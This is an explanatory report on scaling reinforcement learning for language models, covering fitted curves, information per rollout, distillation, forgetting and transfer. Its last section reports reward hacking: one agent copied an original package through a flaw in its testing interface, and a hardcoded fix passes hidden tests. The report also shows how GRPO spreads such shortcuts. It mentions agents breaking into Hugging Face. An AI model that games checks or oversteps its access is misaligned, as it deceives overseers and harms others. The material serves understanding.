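R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the pass rate the curve approaches but never reaches. M is the amount of compute at which the model has made half of its total gain. B sets how steeply the curve rises around M.

Suppose a model starts at a pass rate of 0.30 and has a ceiling of 0.61, a midpoint of 2,000 GPU-hours and a B of 1. After 2,000 GPU-hours, M/C is 1, so the model has gained half of the 0.31 between its start and its ceiling, and its pass rate is about 0.46. After 8,000 GPU-hours, M/C is 1/4, so the gain is 0.31 / 1.25, or about 0.25, and the pass rate is about 0.55. The last column of the table shows the same model with a B of 2, close to the value Khatri and colleagues found for their main recipe.

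| GPU-hours | Pass rate, B = 1 | Pass rate, B = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| 2,000 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 8,000 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| 32,000 | 0.59 | 0.61 |

When B is 1, going from 1,000 to 2,000 hours adds about 5 percentage points. Going from 16,000 to 32,000 hours adds less than 2 points and takes 16 times as many extra hours.

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. They set aside 1,000 of about 53,000 mathematics questions and had the model attempt each one 16 times after every 100 updates. They then fitted curves to the scores, leaving out the first 1,500 GPU-hours because scores often behave irregularly early on. Their longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 had a score ceiling of 0.645 and closely matched the rest of the run. A power law, the kind of curve researchers normally use for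 pretraining, had a ceiling of 1.0 when fitted to the same data, which would mean that the model eventually solves every question.

Three repeats of a smaller run gave ceilings that agreed to within about 0.02, so smaller differences between methods mean little. The predictions also hold only while training stays stable. A recipe modelled on DeepSeek's GRPO became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours because too many responses ran into the length limit. Training typically broke down when the share of cut-off responses reached 10% to 15%, so tracking that share can give a warning that the fitted curve does not.

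### What raises the ceiling

In the first round of experiments, a few choices changed the ceiling a lot. Using 32-bit numbers in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, and replacing DAPO's loss with GSPO or CISPO also raised it. Most other choices, such as how to normalise the advantages, mainly changed how fast the model approached its ceiling.

In the second round, Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then undid one choice at a time and trained each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. This time, all the ceilings were within about 0.02 of each other. Returning to DAPO's loss reduced B from 2.01 to 1.77 but hardly affected the ceiling. Lower precision made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, although it did hurt a larger one. A numerical error that holds back a fragile recipe may therefore do little harm to a robust one. *A Primer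 in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) classifies precision and loss design as affecting efficiency rather than the ceiling, which agrees with the second round but not the first.

Changes to the scale of training had clearer effects:

| Training run | Midpoint (GPU-hours) | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| ScaleRL, 8 billion parameters | 2,542 | 0.610 |
| Longer responses (32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) | 11,272 | 0.645 |
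| Larger batches (2,048 rollouts instead of 768) | 10,909 | 0.645 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 4,242 | 0.710 |

Runs with longer responses or larger batches took more than four times as long to reach the midpoint, so a team that compared only short runs might have rejected those settings. The larger model outperformed the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

A better base model also helps. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits the same kind of curve to ten runs with models of only 20 million parameters. The ceilings range from 0.12 to 0.47. Models with lower pretraining loss tend to have higher ceilings, and pretraining loss explains 90% of the variation. If this holds for large models, the recent improvement in OpenAI's base models also raised what its reinforcement learning could achieve.

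Each of these ceilings applies to one model and one set of tasks. Khatri and colleagues' model trained repeatedly on the same roughly 52,000 questions and stopped learning from the ones it had mastered. A ceiling of 0.61 is therefore not a limit on reinforcement learning in general. A developer who adds new tasks or switches to a better base model gets a new curve with its own ceiling.

### How far ahead the curve can predict

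When compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale, an S-shaped curve is almost straight near its midpoint. In the example with a B of 1, the doublings from 1,000 to 2,000 hours and from 2,000 to 4,000 hours each add 5.2 points. Under a log-linear law, every later doubling would add the same amount. Data from the early part of a run can't show which law is right.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested this with two runs on Qwen3-14B. They fitted both laws, the straight line and the S-shaped curve, to the first 200 updates, then continued to 350, which nearly doubled the compute. Both laws fitted the first 200 updates about equally well. After that, the run with only mathematics problems stayed closer to the straight line, while the run that also included programming problems followed the S-shaped curve and levelled off. With only one run of each kind,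 the difference could be due to chance. Predictions for mathematics tests and for average scores were reliable, but those for individual coding and planning tests were often inaccurate.

In April 2026, Meta reported that pass@1 and pass@16 on the training tasks grew log-linearly with the number of reinforcement learning steps for its model Muse Spark. This growth has to slow eventually because pass rates can't exceed 100%, but Meta had apparently not reached that point.

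*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) covers reinforcement learning outside language models, using the game Craftax. It argues against expecting scaling laws for arbitrary environments because, although its fitted laws were accurate at 10 to 100 times more compute, no single log-linear law described the best results throughout training.

### More attempts or more kinds of task

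A developer with more compute can run more attempts at the same tasks or train on a wider range of tasks. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, varied the number of environments, tasks and attempts per task separately. They measured error as −ln(success rate), which is 0.69 at 50% success and 0.51 at 60%, and fitted

error = K × D^(−α) + floor

where D is the number of environments, tasks or attempts, K is a constant and the floor is the error that remains however large D gets. A larger α means that increasing D helps more. For Qwen3-8B on mathematics and programming, they found:

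| What doubles | α | Reduction in error above the floor |
|---|---|---|
| Environments | 0.41 | 25% |
| Tasks | 0.26 | 16% |
| Attempts per task | 0.11 | 7% |

The runs that varied environments or tasks all had the same number of attempts and updates, so their results differed because of variety rather than compute. Extra attempts used more compute but helped least. In another comparison, two runs with the same compute but different data mixtures ended up 14 percentage points apart.

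Extra tasks barely helped when there were only a few environments. How the environments differed also mattered. In mathematics and programming, all the environments were variations on one Python tool server. For software engineering, websites and apps, He and colleagues could separate new settings, such as another repository, from variations on the same setting. α was 0.44 for new settings and 0.28 for variations. In one test, they replaced 64 variations of a single repository with 8 variations of each of 8 repositories, and success on unfamiliar repositories rose from 18.0% to 26.1%.

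A 14-billion-parameter model trained on a fixed budget, divided according to the fitted curves, reached 51.3%, compared with 42.9% when nearly the whole budget went to extra attempts. The order of the three exponents was the same in every setting tested, but their values varied, and nobody has checked the order on a frontier model.

Other studies found gains from variety. In *RLVE* (2025), models trained on 256 environments did better on 50 unfamiliar ones than models trained on 1, 4 or 16, even though each environment can generate unlimited problems. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), training on 20,000 synthetic problems from four environments led to higher pass@10 on programming than training on 25,000 real contest problems.

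Adding more varied training environments also brings diminishing returns. In *Agent-World* (2026), the average score on four tool-use tests rose from 18.4% with no training environments to 38.5% with 1,978, but the gains became smaller after the first 500. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), gains level off quickly if the added environments are too similar.

### How little a rollout tells the model

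One explanation for these diminishing returns is that reinforcement learning provides very little information for the compute it uses. Toby Ord makes this argument in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. He estimates that a model can learn roughly 3 bits from each token during most of pretraining. In reinforcement learning, it may write 10,000 tokens, or more than a million on a long agent task, before it receives a pass or fail, which carries at most one bit. For the longest tasks, Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides around a millionth as much information per unit of compute as pretraining.

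Most rollouts carry less than a full bit. On the Dwarkesh Podcast website, Dwarkesh Patel gives the standard formula for the average information in a result with success rate p:

information = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

A pass-or-fail result gives the model an average of 1 bit of information per attempt when its success rate is 50%. The average falls to 0.47 bits at a success rate of 10%, about 0.08 at 1% and about 0.01 at 0.1%, because a failure that was almost certain provides almost no information. If the model could see the right answer instead, as in pretraining, it would learn more from hard questions than from easy ones. For example, an answer it had given a probability of 1% would provide 6.6 bits.

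Patel adds that a model may need about as much compute to raise its success rate from 0.001% to 0.01% as from 1% to 10%. If so, a model that starts weak spends most of its training at success rates so low that a rollout provides almost no information. Its updates during this period are also erratic, because a batch contains either no successes or one that dominates the update.

Both writers concede that bits aren't equally valuable. Some pretraining bits encode the exact wording of forum comments, which hardly anyone needs a model to know, while a reward indicates whether the model did the task. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts, for example, provided at most 5.3 million bits about whether its answers were right, less than a megabyte. At Ord's 3 bits per token, pretraining its base model provided up to 44 trillion bits. Per unit of compute, reinforcement learning offered about 300,000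 times less information, yet the model's AIME score rose by 62 points. Choosing between solutions that the base model can already produce takes much less information than learning mathematics.

Developers can also make feedback more detailed by scoring individual steps or giving partial credit. Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a finer score. Ord and colleagues compared a plain pass or fail with rewards that included at least three checks along the way. Adding the checks helped as much as making 1.4 to 2.1 times as many attempts, a useful gain but tiny beside a millionfold gap. Choosing tasks of suitable difficulty can help more, since a task with a 50% success rate provides 12 times as much information as one with a 1% rate.

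The information argument sets an upper limit on what a model can learn from a rollout, but it doesn't predict how much the model's scores will rise. Khatri and colleagues' model was still improving after 50,000 GPU-hours, and Muse Spark's scores kept rising with more training. Because each rollout provides little information, reinforcement learning needs a lot of compute, especially on long tasks with rare successes, but so far it has still worked.

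### Longer training and longer thinking

Reasoning models improve when they train for longer and when they think for longer about each question. Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* separates the two effects using charts OpenAI published for o1. With 100 times as much computation per question, o1's AIME score rose from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times as much reinforcement learning, it rose only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much training. OpenAI's chart for o3 shows a similar rate, with the score rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in training.

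Ten times as much reinforcement learning improves scores about as much as letting the model write three times as many tokens. Ord finds the same ratio between o1 and o3. Because o1 had less training, it needs roughly three times as many tokens to match o3.

The two kinds of gain are hard to separate completely. Ord estimates that training the first reasoning models improved their results somewhat at a fixed response length, but that most of the gain came from chains of thought about 30 times as long, which the training had made useful. The training curve probably also includes some gain from longer thinking, since responses often get longer during training, as R1-Zero's did.

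Agents can also get better results by working longer, without any change to the model's weights. *EdgeBench* (2026) covers five frontier agents that worked on 134 tasks for at least 12 hours each, with feedback from the environment. Their performance over time followed the same type of S-shaped curve, so such a curve doesn't prove that training caused the improvement.

For a developer, the main difference is that training is a one-time cost, while longer thinking costs more every time someone uses the model. In Ord's example, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total training cost from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining. That 9% increase brings about the same benefit as tripling the cost of every answer. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as pretraining, the next tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times the cost of pretraining, which is 5.5 times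 as much.

In October 2025, Ord expected reinforcement learning to stay cheap to scale for perhaps one more tenfold increase in compute. He estimated that an improvement like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times as much reinforcement learning compute, which is far out of reach. This estimate multiplies two rough conversion rates, and OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes of its o1 charts. It also assumes a constant rate of return, although developers keep changing their tasks, algorithms and base models. Frontier models have improved a lot since October 2025, but so have OpenAI's base models, so the improvement doesn't show whether Ord was right about reinforcement learning.

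### Where the money goes

Because generating rollouts takes most of the compute (64 of the 80 GPUs in most of Khatri and colleagues' experiments), a GPU-hour produces far fewer rollouts when tasks are long. If tasks become ten times as long, the same GPUs complete at most about a tenth as many per hour.

Lambert lists several reasons why reinforcement learning costs frontier developers much more than small experiments suggest:

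- **Long rollouts.** Some tasks take hours or days. Even at Microsoft AI, which Lambert doesn't count as a frontier developer, attempts at the longer tasks probably run to millions of tokens.
- **Memory.** The model stores intermediate results for every earlier token, so a chip can handle fewer long attempts at once.
- **Grading models.** A language model that reads a 100,000-token attempt separately for each of ten criteria processes a million tokens to produce one score.
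- **Monitoring.** After the incident in July 2026 in which its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models' reasoning adds about 20% to the compute of the work it monitors.

If generating attempts takes 80% of the compute, as in Khatri and colleagues' setup, and monitoring an attempt takes a fifth as much compute as generating it, monitoring every attempt would raise the total by 16%.

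## How skills are combined and how far they carry to other tasks

A finished model has to solve mathematics problems, fix software, search the web and hold a conversation, and training it on one of these skills can make it worse at another. Developers used to add skills mostly one stage at a time. In 2026 several began to train a separate model for each skill and then train a single model to imitate them all.

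### One stage after another

DeepSeek-R1 is the best-known example of the older approach. DeepSeek trained it in two rounds, each with fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. Lambert describes R1-Zero as the source of the reasoning behaviours for the full run. For the second round of fine-tuning, DeepSeek had the partly trained model write many responses and kept the good ones, a method called rejection sampling.

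The order of the stages matters because each one rewards only some of the model's skills. R1's score on Arena-Hard, for example, fell during the reasoning stage, so later stages had to make up for the loss. Longer sequences need more of these corrections. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes six rounds of reinforcement learning after fine-tuning, covering instruction following, a mixture of tool use and science, human preferences, long documents, competitive programming and software engineering. NVIDIA added a distillation stage between the second and third rounds to limit the damage to skills learned earlier.

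### Many specialists, one student

The Chinese company Xiaomi introduced the newer recipe in its *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) and named it multi-teacher on-policy distillation. Xiaomi first fine-tunes a general model, then uses reinforcement learning to train separate specialists in search, coding, tool use, mathematics, general reasoning and safety. Finally, a single student model attempts tasks from all these fields. The matching specialist acts as the teacher for each task and scores every token the student writes.

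Lambert lists DeepSeek-V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra among the models that followed, and says the latest GPT models use the method too. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that distillation from more than ten teachers completely replaced DeepSeek's earlier stage of reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks. DeepSeek also trained separate specialists for different amounts of reasoning, with different length penalties, so that the final model can answer quickly or think for a long time. NVIDIA made a smaller change, keeping a round of reinforcement learning for the student before distillation begins (*Nemotron 3 Ultra*, 2026).

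Training separate specialists is easier to organise. One team can train the coding specialist while another works on search, and a developer can replace one teacher without repeating the rest of the process. Xiaomi also suggests repeating the cycle, using the finished student as the starting point for new specialists.

### What the student learns from each token

In Xiaomi's version, the advantage of token t in the student's response is

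Aₜ = ln [π_teacher(token t | prompt and earlier tokens) / π_student(token t | prompt and earlier tokens)]

Suppose the student is fixing a bug and writes a token that begins a command to run the tests. The student gave this token a probability of 30% and the coding teacher gives it 60%, so its advantage is ln 2, or +0.69. Later the student writes a token that begins a command to delete a file. The student gave this token a probability of 20% and the teacher gives it 2%, so its advantage is ln 0.1, or −2.30. When both models give a token the same probability, its advantage is zero. The update then works like the policy gradient, except that every token has its own advantage.

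Xiaomi usually adds GRPO's advantage, multiplied by a constant, to this formula so that the student also gets credit for a correct result. Without this term, the student could do no better under the formula than match its teachers exactly.

The average of Aₜ over the tokens a student might write is the negative of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

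KL(student ‖ teacher) = Σ π_student × ln(π_student / π_teacher)

Training on one sampled token at a time gives a noisy estimate of this average. If the student is evenly split between two tokens and the teacher prefers one of them by 90% to 10%, the advantage is +0.59 or −1.61, depending on which token the student picks. The true average is −0.51. DeepSeek found that this noise often made training unstable, so it computes the full sum over a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens. Storing all those probabilities for every teacher would take too much space, so DeepSeek stores each teacher's last internal state for each token and recalculates the probabilities when needed.

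*Micius-Flash* (2026), which has four teachers, uses an approximation that takes less compute. It keeps the teacher's 32 most likely tokens and combines the rest into one category. It also swaps the two models in the KL formula. Suppose the teacher uses methods A and B equally often and the student almost always uses A. DeepSeek's version mainly penalises the student for doing things the teacher rarely does, so the student gets little penalty for favouring A. The swapped version penalises the student more heavily for neglecting B, so it should preserve more variety.

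In both versions, the student learns from its own attempts. Xiaomi could have fine-tuned it on the specialists' solutions instead, but then the student would train only on situations that the specialists get into. A student that makes a mistake in 5% of its steps will make at least one mistake in more than 99% of its attempts at a 100-step task, and near-perfect solutions contain few examples of how to recover. When the student learns from its own attempts, the teacher also scores what it does after a mistake. Those scores may be less reliable, since the teacher rarely gets into such situations itself.

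### What merging loses

Xiaomi published scores for the student before and after distillation, and for the best teacher on each test. Where no specialist was better than the student, the teacher was a copy of the student from before distillation.

| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
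| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 84.9 | 84.9 (own copy) | 84.3 |
| Arena-Hard, hard prompts | 50.0 | 50.0 (own copy) | 54.1 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | 90.1 (own copy) | 86.2 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |

In mathematics and programming, the student matched its teachers to within a few tenths of a point, and differences that small mean little. It closed almost 90% of the gap with its teacher in software engineering, but less than a third in web research, where it ended 6.3 points below the teacher. It also lost 3.9 points in creative writing, although its teacher there was a copy of itself. The web research and creative writing results contradict Xiaomi's claim that the method preserves the best teacher's performance in every field.

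The loss in creative writing shows that the same weights serve every field, so learning from the coding teacher can change how the model writes stories. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* describes a safeguard similar to Xiaomi's. In environments that don't belong to any specialist, a frozen copy of the student's starting version acts as the teacher. This copy has no effect until the student begins to drift from its starting behavior, and then it pulls the student back.

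Developers also have to decide how much practice the student gets with each teacher. *Nash-MOPD* (2026) compares three ways of dividing the training prompts between mathematics, programming and following instructions. It measures the remaining distance between student and teacher on a scale where 1 is roughly the distance at the start and 0 is the target. None of the three methods was best in all fields. Dividing the prompts in proportion to the amount of data in each field brought the student closest to the programming teacher, but left a distance of 0.131 in mathematics, compared with 0.051 for the best method. In following instructions, the distance was 1.636, so the student ended up further from that teacher than it had started. Another method reduced that distance to 0.277. These distances are differences in token probabilities, so they don't show how much the student's test scores would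 suffer.

*A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists three decisions that every such method requires: which teacher to use, how much weight to give it, and how to handle conflicts.

### Why reinforcement learning forgets less than fine-tuning

When a neural network learns a new task, it often gets worse at old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that reinforcement learning causes much less of it than supervised fine-tuning. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, using the same prompts for both methods, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks covering general knowledge, common sense, programming and following instructions. They trained dozens of versions with different settings to compare the least forgetting each method allowed at a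 given level of success on the new task.

Scores on the old benchmarks hardly changed as the model got better at the new task through reinforcement learning, but they dropped a lot with fine-tuning, especially when the new task was mathematics. The reinforcement learning used GRPO with a reward of 1 or 0 and no penalty for moving away from the original model, so such a penalty can't explain the difference.

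Shenfeld and colleagues explain the difference between reinforcement learning and fine-tuning by how far each moves the model's answers. They tested this on a small network that is shown a handwritten digit and is correct if it names any digit of the same parity, even or odd. For example, the network might be shown a 4 and answer "4" with a probability of 40%, "8" with 10% and "9" with 50%. Both "4" and "8" are correct. Reinforcement learning removes the wrong answer and keeps the ratio between the right ones, which gives 80% for "4" and 20% for "8". If the fine-tuning examples happen to label every even digit "8", the network learns to answer "8" every time. Both results are fully accurate, but the KL divergence of the new answers from the old ones is 0.69 for reinforcement learning and 2.30 for fine-tuning.

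In the digit experiment, the KL divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever method caused it. This figure is for the divergence from the original model to the new one. In the other direction, it explained 93%. The size of the change in the weights explained at most 58%. For the language models, the KL divergence explained 71%, which leaves room for other causes.

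Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own attempts and makes wrong attempts less likely, and either difference from fine-tuning could explain why it causes less forgetting. To separate the two, the researchers trained the model only on its own correct answers, much as STaR did, and this caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. A method that used wrong answers from another model caused about as much forgetting as ordinary fine-tuning, so the benefit comes from using the model's own attempts. Fine-tuning can cause even less forgetting than reinforcement learning if the examples are close enough to what the model would have written. In the digit experiment, the researchers calculated the labels with the smallest possible KL divergence, and training on these caused the least forgetting.

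These were small models, and Shenfeld and colleagues say that nobody knows whether the relationship holds for frontier models. Later studies on models of similar or moderately larger size support the main finding but add exceptions. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) trained the same 3-billion-parameter model on science questions and examined its circuits, which are groups of components that work together on a computation. Reinforcement learning preserved more of these circuits but learned the new task more slowly, and KL divergence alone did not fully predict the forgetting. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that models that had learned from DeepSeek-R1 lost almost none of their ability to follow instructions during further reinforcement learning.

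Cheng and colleagues ran a larger comparison in October 2026. They trained Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B on 48,000 mathematics problems with GRPO, and trained other copies on 40,000 solutions written by Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning on the solutions made Gemma worse at everything tested outside mathematics. Qwen also got worse at many tasks, but it improved on some, and on GPQA Diamond it beat the models trained with reinforcement learning. The solutions came from a larger Qwen model, so they were probably closer to what Qwen3-14B would have written than to what Gemma would have, which fits the explanation in *RL's Razor*. But reinforcement learning also made both models worse at some tasks. The learning rate was 50 times as high for fine-tuning as for reinforcement learning, which may explain some of the difference between the methods.

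These results also suggest that fine-tuning could be made safer by using examples close to the model's own outputs. Such examples reduced forgetting in work by Chen and colleagues (2026), cited in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026). On-policy distillation should have the same advantage because the student learns from its own attempts, but it doesn't prevent all losses, since MiMo-V2-Flash still got worse at creative writing.

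### The bet on many environments

A model that keeps its old skills may still be no better at tasks it hasn't trained on. Developers can't build an environment for every job, so they depend on skills carrying over. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel writes that the laboratories are betting that a model that learns to complete millions of checkable tasks in thousands of varied environments will acquire general skills, such as how to make progress on a vague task for weeks despite errors. It could then use these skills in jobs for which nobody has built an environment.

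Supporters of this view accept that models learn very inefficiently during training, but point out that a developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of uses. They care instead about how quickly the finished model can pick up something new within a session, and they think more reinforcement learning improves that too.

Beren Millidge, the chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, believes reinforcement learning already generalises to some extent in practice. He therefore thinks it unlikely that models will excel at everything people put into a benchmark or an environment but still fail in the real world. He raised this possibility in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, a discussion published by Patel (2026), when asked what might prevent superintelligence by 2036.

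Scale AI's Chetan Rane is more cautious. "There's proof that some amount of generalization happens," he told Kantrowitz. "But there are fundamental limitations." He also sees the leading models diverging as their developers concentrate on different kinds of work, which would make sense if skills carry over only partly. But Scale AI sells environments, and customers need more of them if each teaches only a narrow skill.

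### Transfer from mathematics and code

Experiments give mixed evidence on how far skills carry to other tasks. Absolute Zero's training on code alone also improved the model's mathematics, though probably partly by teaching it to answer questions properly. Xiaomi reports that training on about 120,000 coding environments also improved its model at other agent tasks, mathematics and general reasoning. However, the company is reporting on its own model, and several of those tests are fairly close to coding.

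Cheng and colleagues provide a better test because they trained their models on mathematics alone. On BoxNet, a planning puzzle, the Qwen model's success rate on the first attempt rose from 3.8% to 9.9%. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the share it solved at least once rose from 34% to 51%. So training on mathematics improved the model's ability at a quite different task, beyond making it more consistent on problems it could already solve. But after the same training, Gemma got worse at BoxNet on the first attempt, and on many tasks outside mathematics the two models' scores moved in opposite directions. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming but didn't improve its results on every task.

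To find out why, the researchers compared the methods Qwen used before and after training. Qwen attempted each of 240 questions 16 times, and a language model sorted the attempts by method. The average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. For one programming problem, the base model used three methods, while the trained model used binary search all 16 times. About 13% of the trained model's attempts used a method the base model hadn't used on that question. Many of these methods may not be new, because a method that the base model uses 4% of the time has about an even chance of not appearing in 16 attempts.

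They then worked out a simplified theory in which a model first chooses a method and then carries it out. Training removes the methods that didn't work on the training problems and keeps the rest in the same proportions. Suppose that on a new kind of puzzle the model chooses algebra 50% of the time, systematic search 30% and guessing 20%, and only search works. If both algebra and search worked on the training problems, guessing disappears and the model chooses search in 0.3 / 0.8, or 37.5%, of its attempts, up from 30%, so the training has carried over to the new puzzle. If only algebra worked in training, the model stops searching and can no longer solve the puzzle.

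In this theory, fine-tuning on examples is riskier because the model keeps only the methods that appear in the examples. If every example uses algebra, the model stops searching, even if searching would also have solved the training problems. The theory also implies that varied environments help, because more methods are useful in at least one of them. It doesn't cover the possibility that the model learns a completely new method, so it can't show how well the laboratories' bet could turn out.

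Fine-tuning can transfer better than reinforcement learning. In *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) trained models on problems with images, and the fine-tuned model then did better on text-only problems than the one trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. On the image problems, fine-tuning with 2,000 examples worked about as well as reinforcement learning with 20,000 problems. The weakest model averaged 33.0 with fine-tuning and 31.4 with GRPO. The strongest averaged 53.6 with fine-tuning, 54.2 with GRPO and 56.0 with DAPO, another reinforcement learning method. Yu and colleagues explain that a weak model fails too often to learn much from rewards. The fine-tuning examples also came from Qwen models, some of them larger than the student, so they may have added knowledge that the student lacked.

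### Uneven success in OpenAI's research

Real work gives a rougher idea of how far today's models can apply their skills. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often coding agents complete tasks from the company's own research without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For those that would take four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports two further categories, which the table includes:

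| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving models | 25% |

Agents' success rates vary widely even across tasks within a single company. An agent that can monitor a training run and notice problems often can't start one correctly. The success rate is lowest for a kind of programming, although developers train models on programming more than on almost anything else. Fixing a bug in a public repository may have little in common with writing the software that serves a frontier model.

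These figures do not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's base models also improved a lot in 2026, and the tasks in one category may be longer or harder than those in another. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that the rise since March may also be due to researchers changing which tasks they give to agents.

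If agents could build environments reliably, developers could produce far more of them and test the bet on a larger scale. With a success rate of 29%, people still have to do or correct most of the work.

### Learning on the job

Patel doubts that training before release can be enough, however many environments developers build. Much of what a worker needs to know comes up only on the job, such as how a particular company operates and which mistakes the worker tends to make there. A model receives this information constantly in use, but its weights don't change, so it loses what it learned when the session ends. Patel compares such a model to a brilliant graduate student given endless case studies but never allowed an internship. He estimates that 30% to 50% of a lab's compute goes to serving users and does almost nothing to improve the model.

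He therefore expects the next breakthrough to come from continual learning, in which models keep updating their weights during deployment. The usual reply is that a long enough context window, the text a model can take into account at once, can serve the same purpose. People often say that a new employee takes six months to become productive. A model that could keep six months of work in its context window might learn the job without any change to its weights.

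Context windows are still far too short to hold all of that work word for word. At 19 tokens per second, the rate *Avalon-M1* uses to convert tokens into time, an agent would fill a million-token window in less than 15 hours. Six months of eight-hour working days would produce about 68 million tokens. But the agent wouldn't need to keep every word, and choosing what to keep can help a lot. MiMo-V2-Flash's BrowseComp score rose from 45.4 to 58.3 when Xiaomi added a method for managing the model's context.

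Models also don't use everything in a long context equally well. On a test of finding information in a million tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 83.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 92.9. On CorpusQA, which asks questions about a large collection of documents, they scored 62.0 and 71.7. Reasoning helps, as supporters of the bet would expect. Without it, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored only 44.7 on the first test. But these tests mostly measure whether a model can find and use facts, which is easier than becoming good at a job.

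Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has remarked that models may get worse when users give them longer contexts than they had in training. Patel takes this as a warning. If skills don't carry over from short contexts to long ones, he doubts that they will carry over from office tasks to building a company. He admits that he may be reading too much into the remark. DeepSeek trained V4 on progressively longer texts, from 4,000 tokens to a million, rather than on short texts alone. Difficulty with long texts could also be a technical weakness in how models process them, and may not show much about how well they apply skills to new kinds of work.

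His objection to relying on context doesn't depend on that remark. The stored context grows as the model learns from more users, whereas people compress their experience, which he thinks helps them generalise. Putting the lessons into the weights would avoid the growing context but bring back the risk of forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues present their results as a step towards models that keep learning after release, since training on a model's own attempts damages old skills less. But their models still needed a reward for each attempt, and most work people give a deployed model comes without a verifier.

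## When models learn to satisfy the verifier instead of doing the task

A model can sometimes produce a result that passes the verifier without doing the task. Training then makes that behaviour more likely, just as it would a real solution. Researchers call this reward hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an example from about ten years earlier, in which an agent in a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

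According to OpenAI, most reward hacks by language models are simple shortcuts, such as finding the answer on a public website or in a project's version history. The hacks have become more elaborate as models have become more capable. In one case, an agent that had to recreate a software package obtained the original through an unknown flaw in its testing interface, copied it into its submission and received a high reward.

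### A fix that works for one number

The page-counting bug from the coding environment shows how a shortcut can pass hidden tests. The function counted one page too many whenever the last page was full, such as 3 pages instead of 2 for 20 items with 10 per page. The correct fix is to divide the number of items by the page size and round up. A model could instead add a line that returns 2 for 20 items and leave the faulty formula in place for every other number. This version passes the hidden tests, which try 20 and 25 items, but it returns 4 pages instead of 3 for 30 items.

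The model can do this without seeing the tests, because the user's report mentioned 20 items and programmers often test a fix with the number from the report. A test with 30 items would catch the shortcut, and tests with a few randomly chosen numbers would make special cases nearly useless. But the developer has to think of such tests in advance for every task in the pool.

### Why harder tasks favour shortcuts

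GRPO uses only the reward, so it treats the special case and the real fix alike. Suppose 12 of 16 rollouts contain the real fix, one contains the special case and three fail. All 13 passing rollouts get an advantage of +0.48. If the rollout with the special case is the only one of the 16 to pass, it gets +3.87 and is the only one that training reinforces.

Training can reinforce a shortcut only after the model has taken it, but long runs make this likely. A model that takes a particular shortcut once in 100,000 attempts would take it about 53 times in a run with as many attempts as R1-Zero's.

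How quickly the shortcut then spreads depends on how well the model does without it. The next table extends the earlier calculation with a single decision. The model either makes an honest attempt or takes a shortcut that passes 90% of the time, and at first it takes the shortcut 2% of the time. The middle column shows how much higher the average advantage is for a shortcut than for an honest attempt at the start. The last column uses the same invented step size as before and assumes that honest attempts don't improve.

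| Honest attempts that pass | Extra advantage of the shortcut | Updates until half of all attempts use it |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | never |
| 50% | 0.8 | about 140 |
| 10% | 2.5 | about 50 |
| 1% | 5.4 | about 30 |

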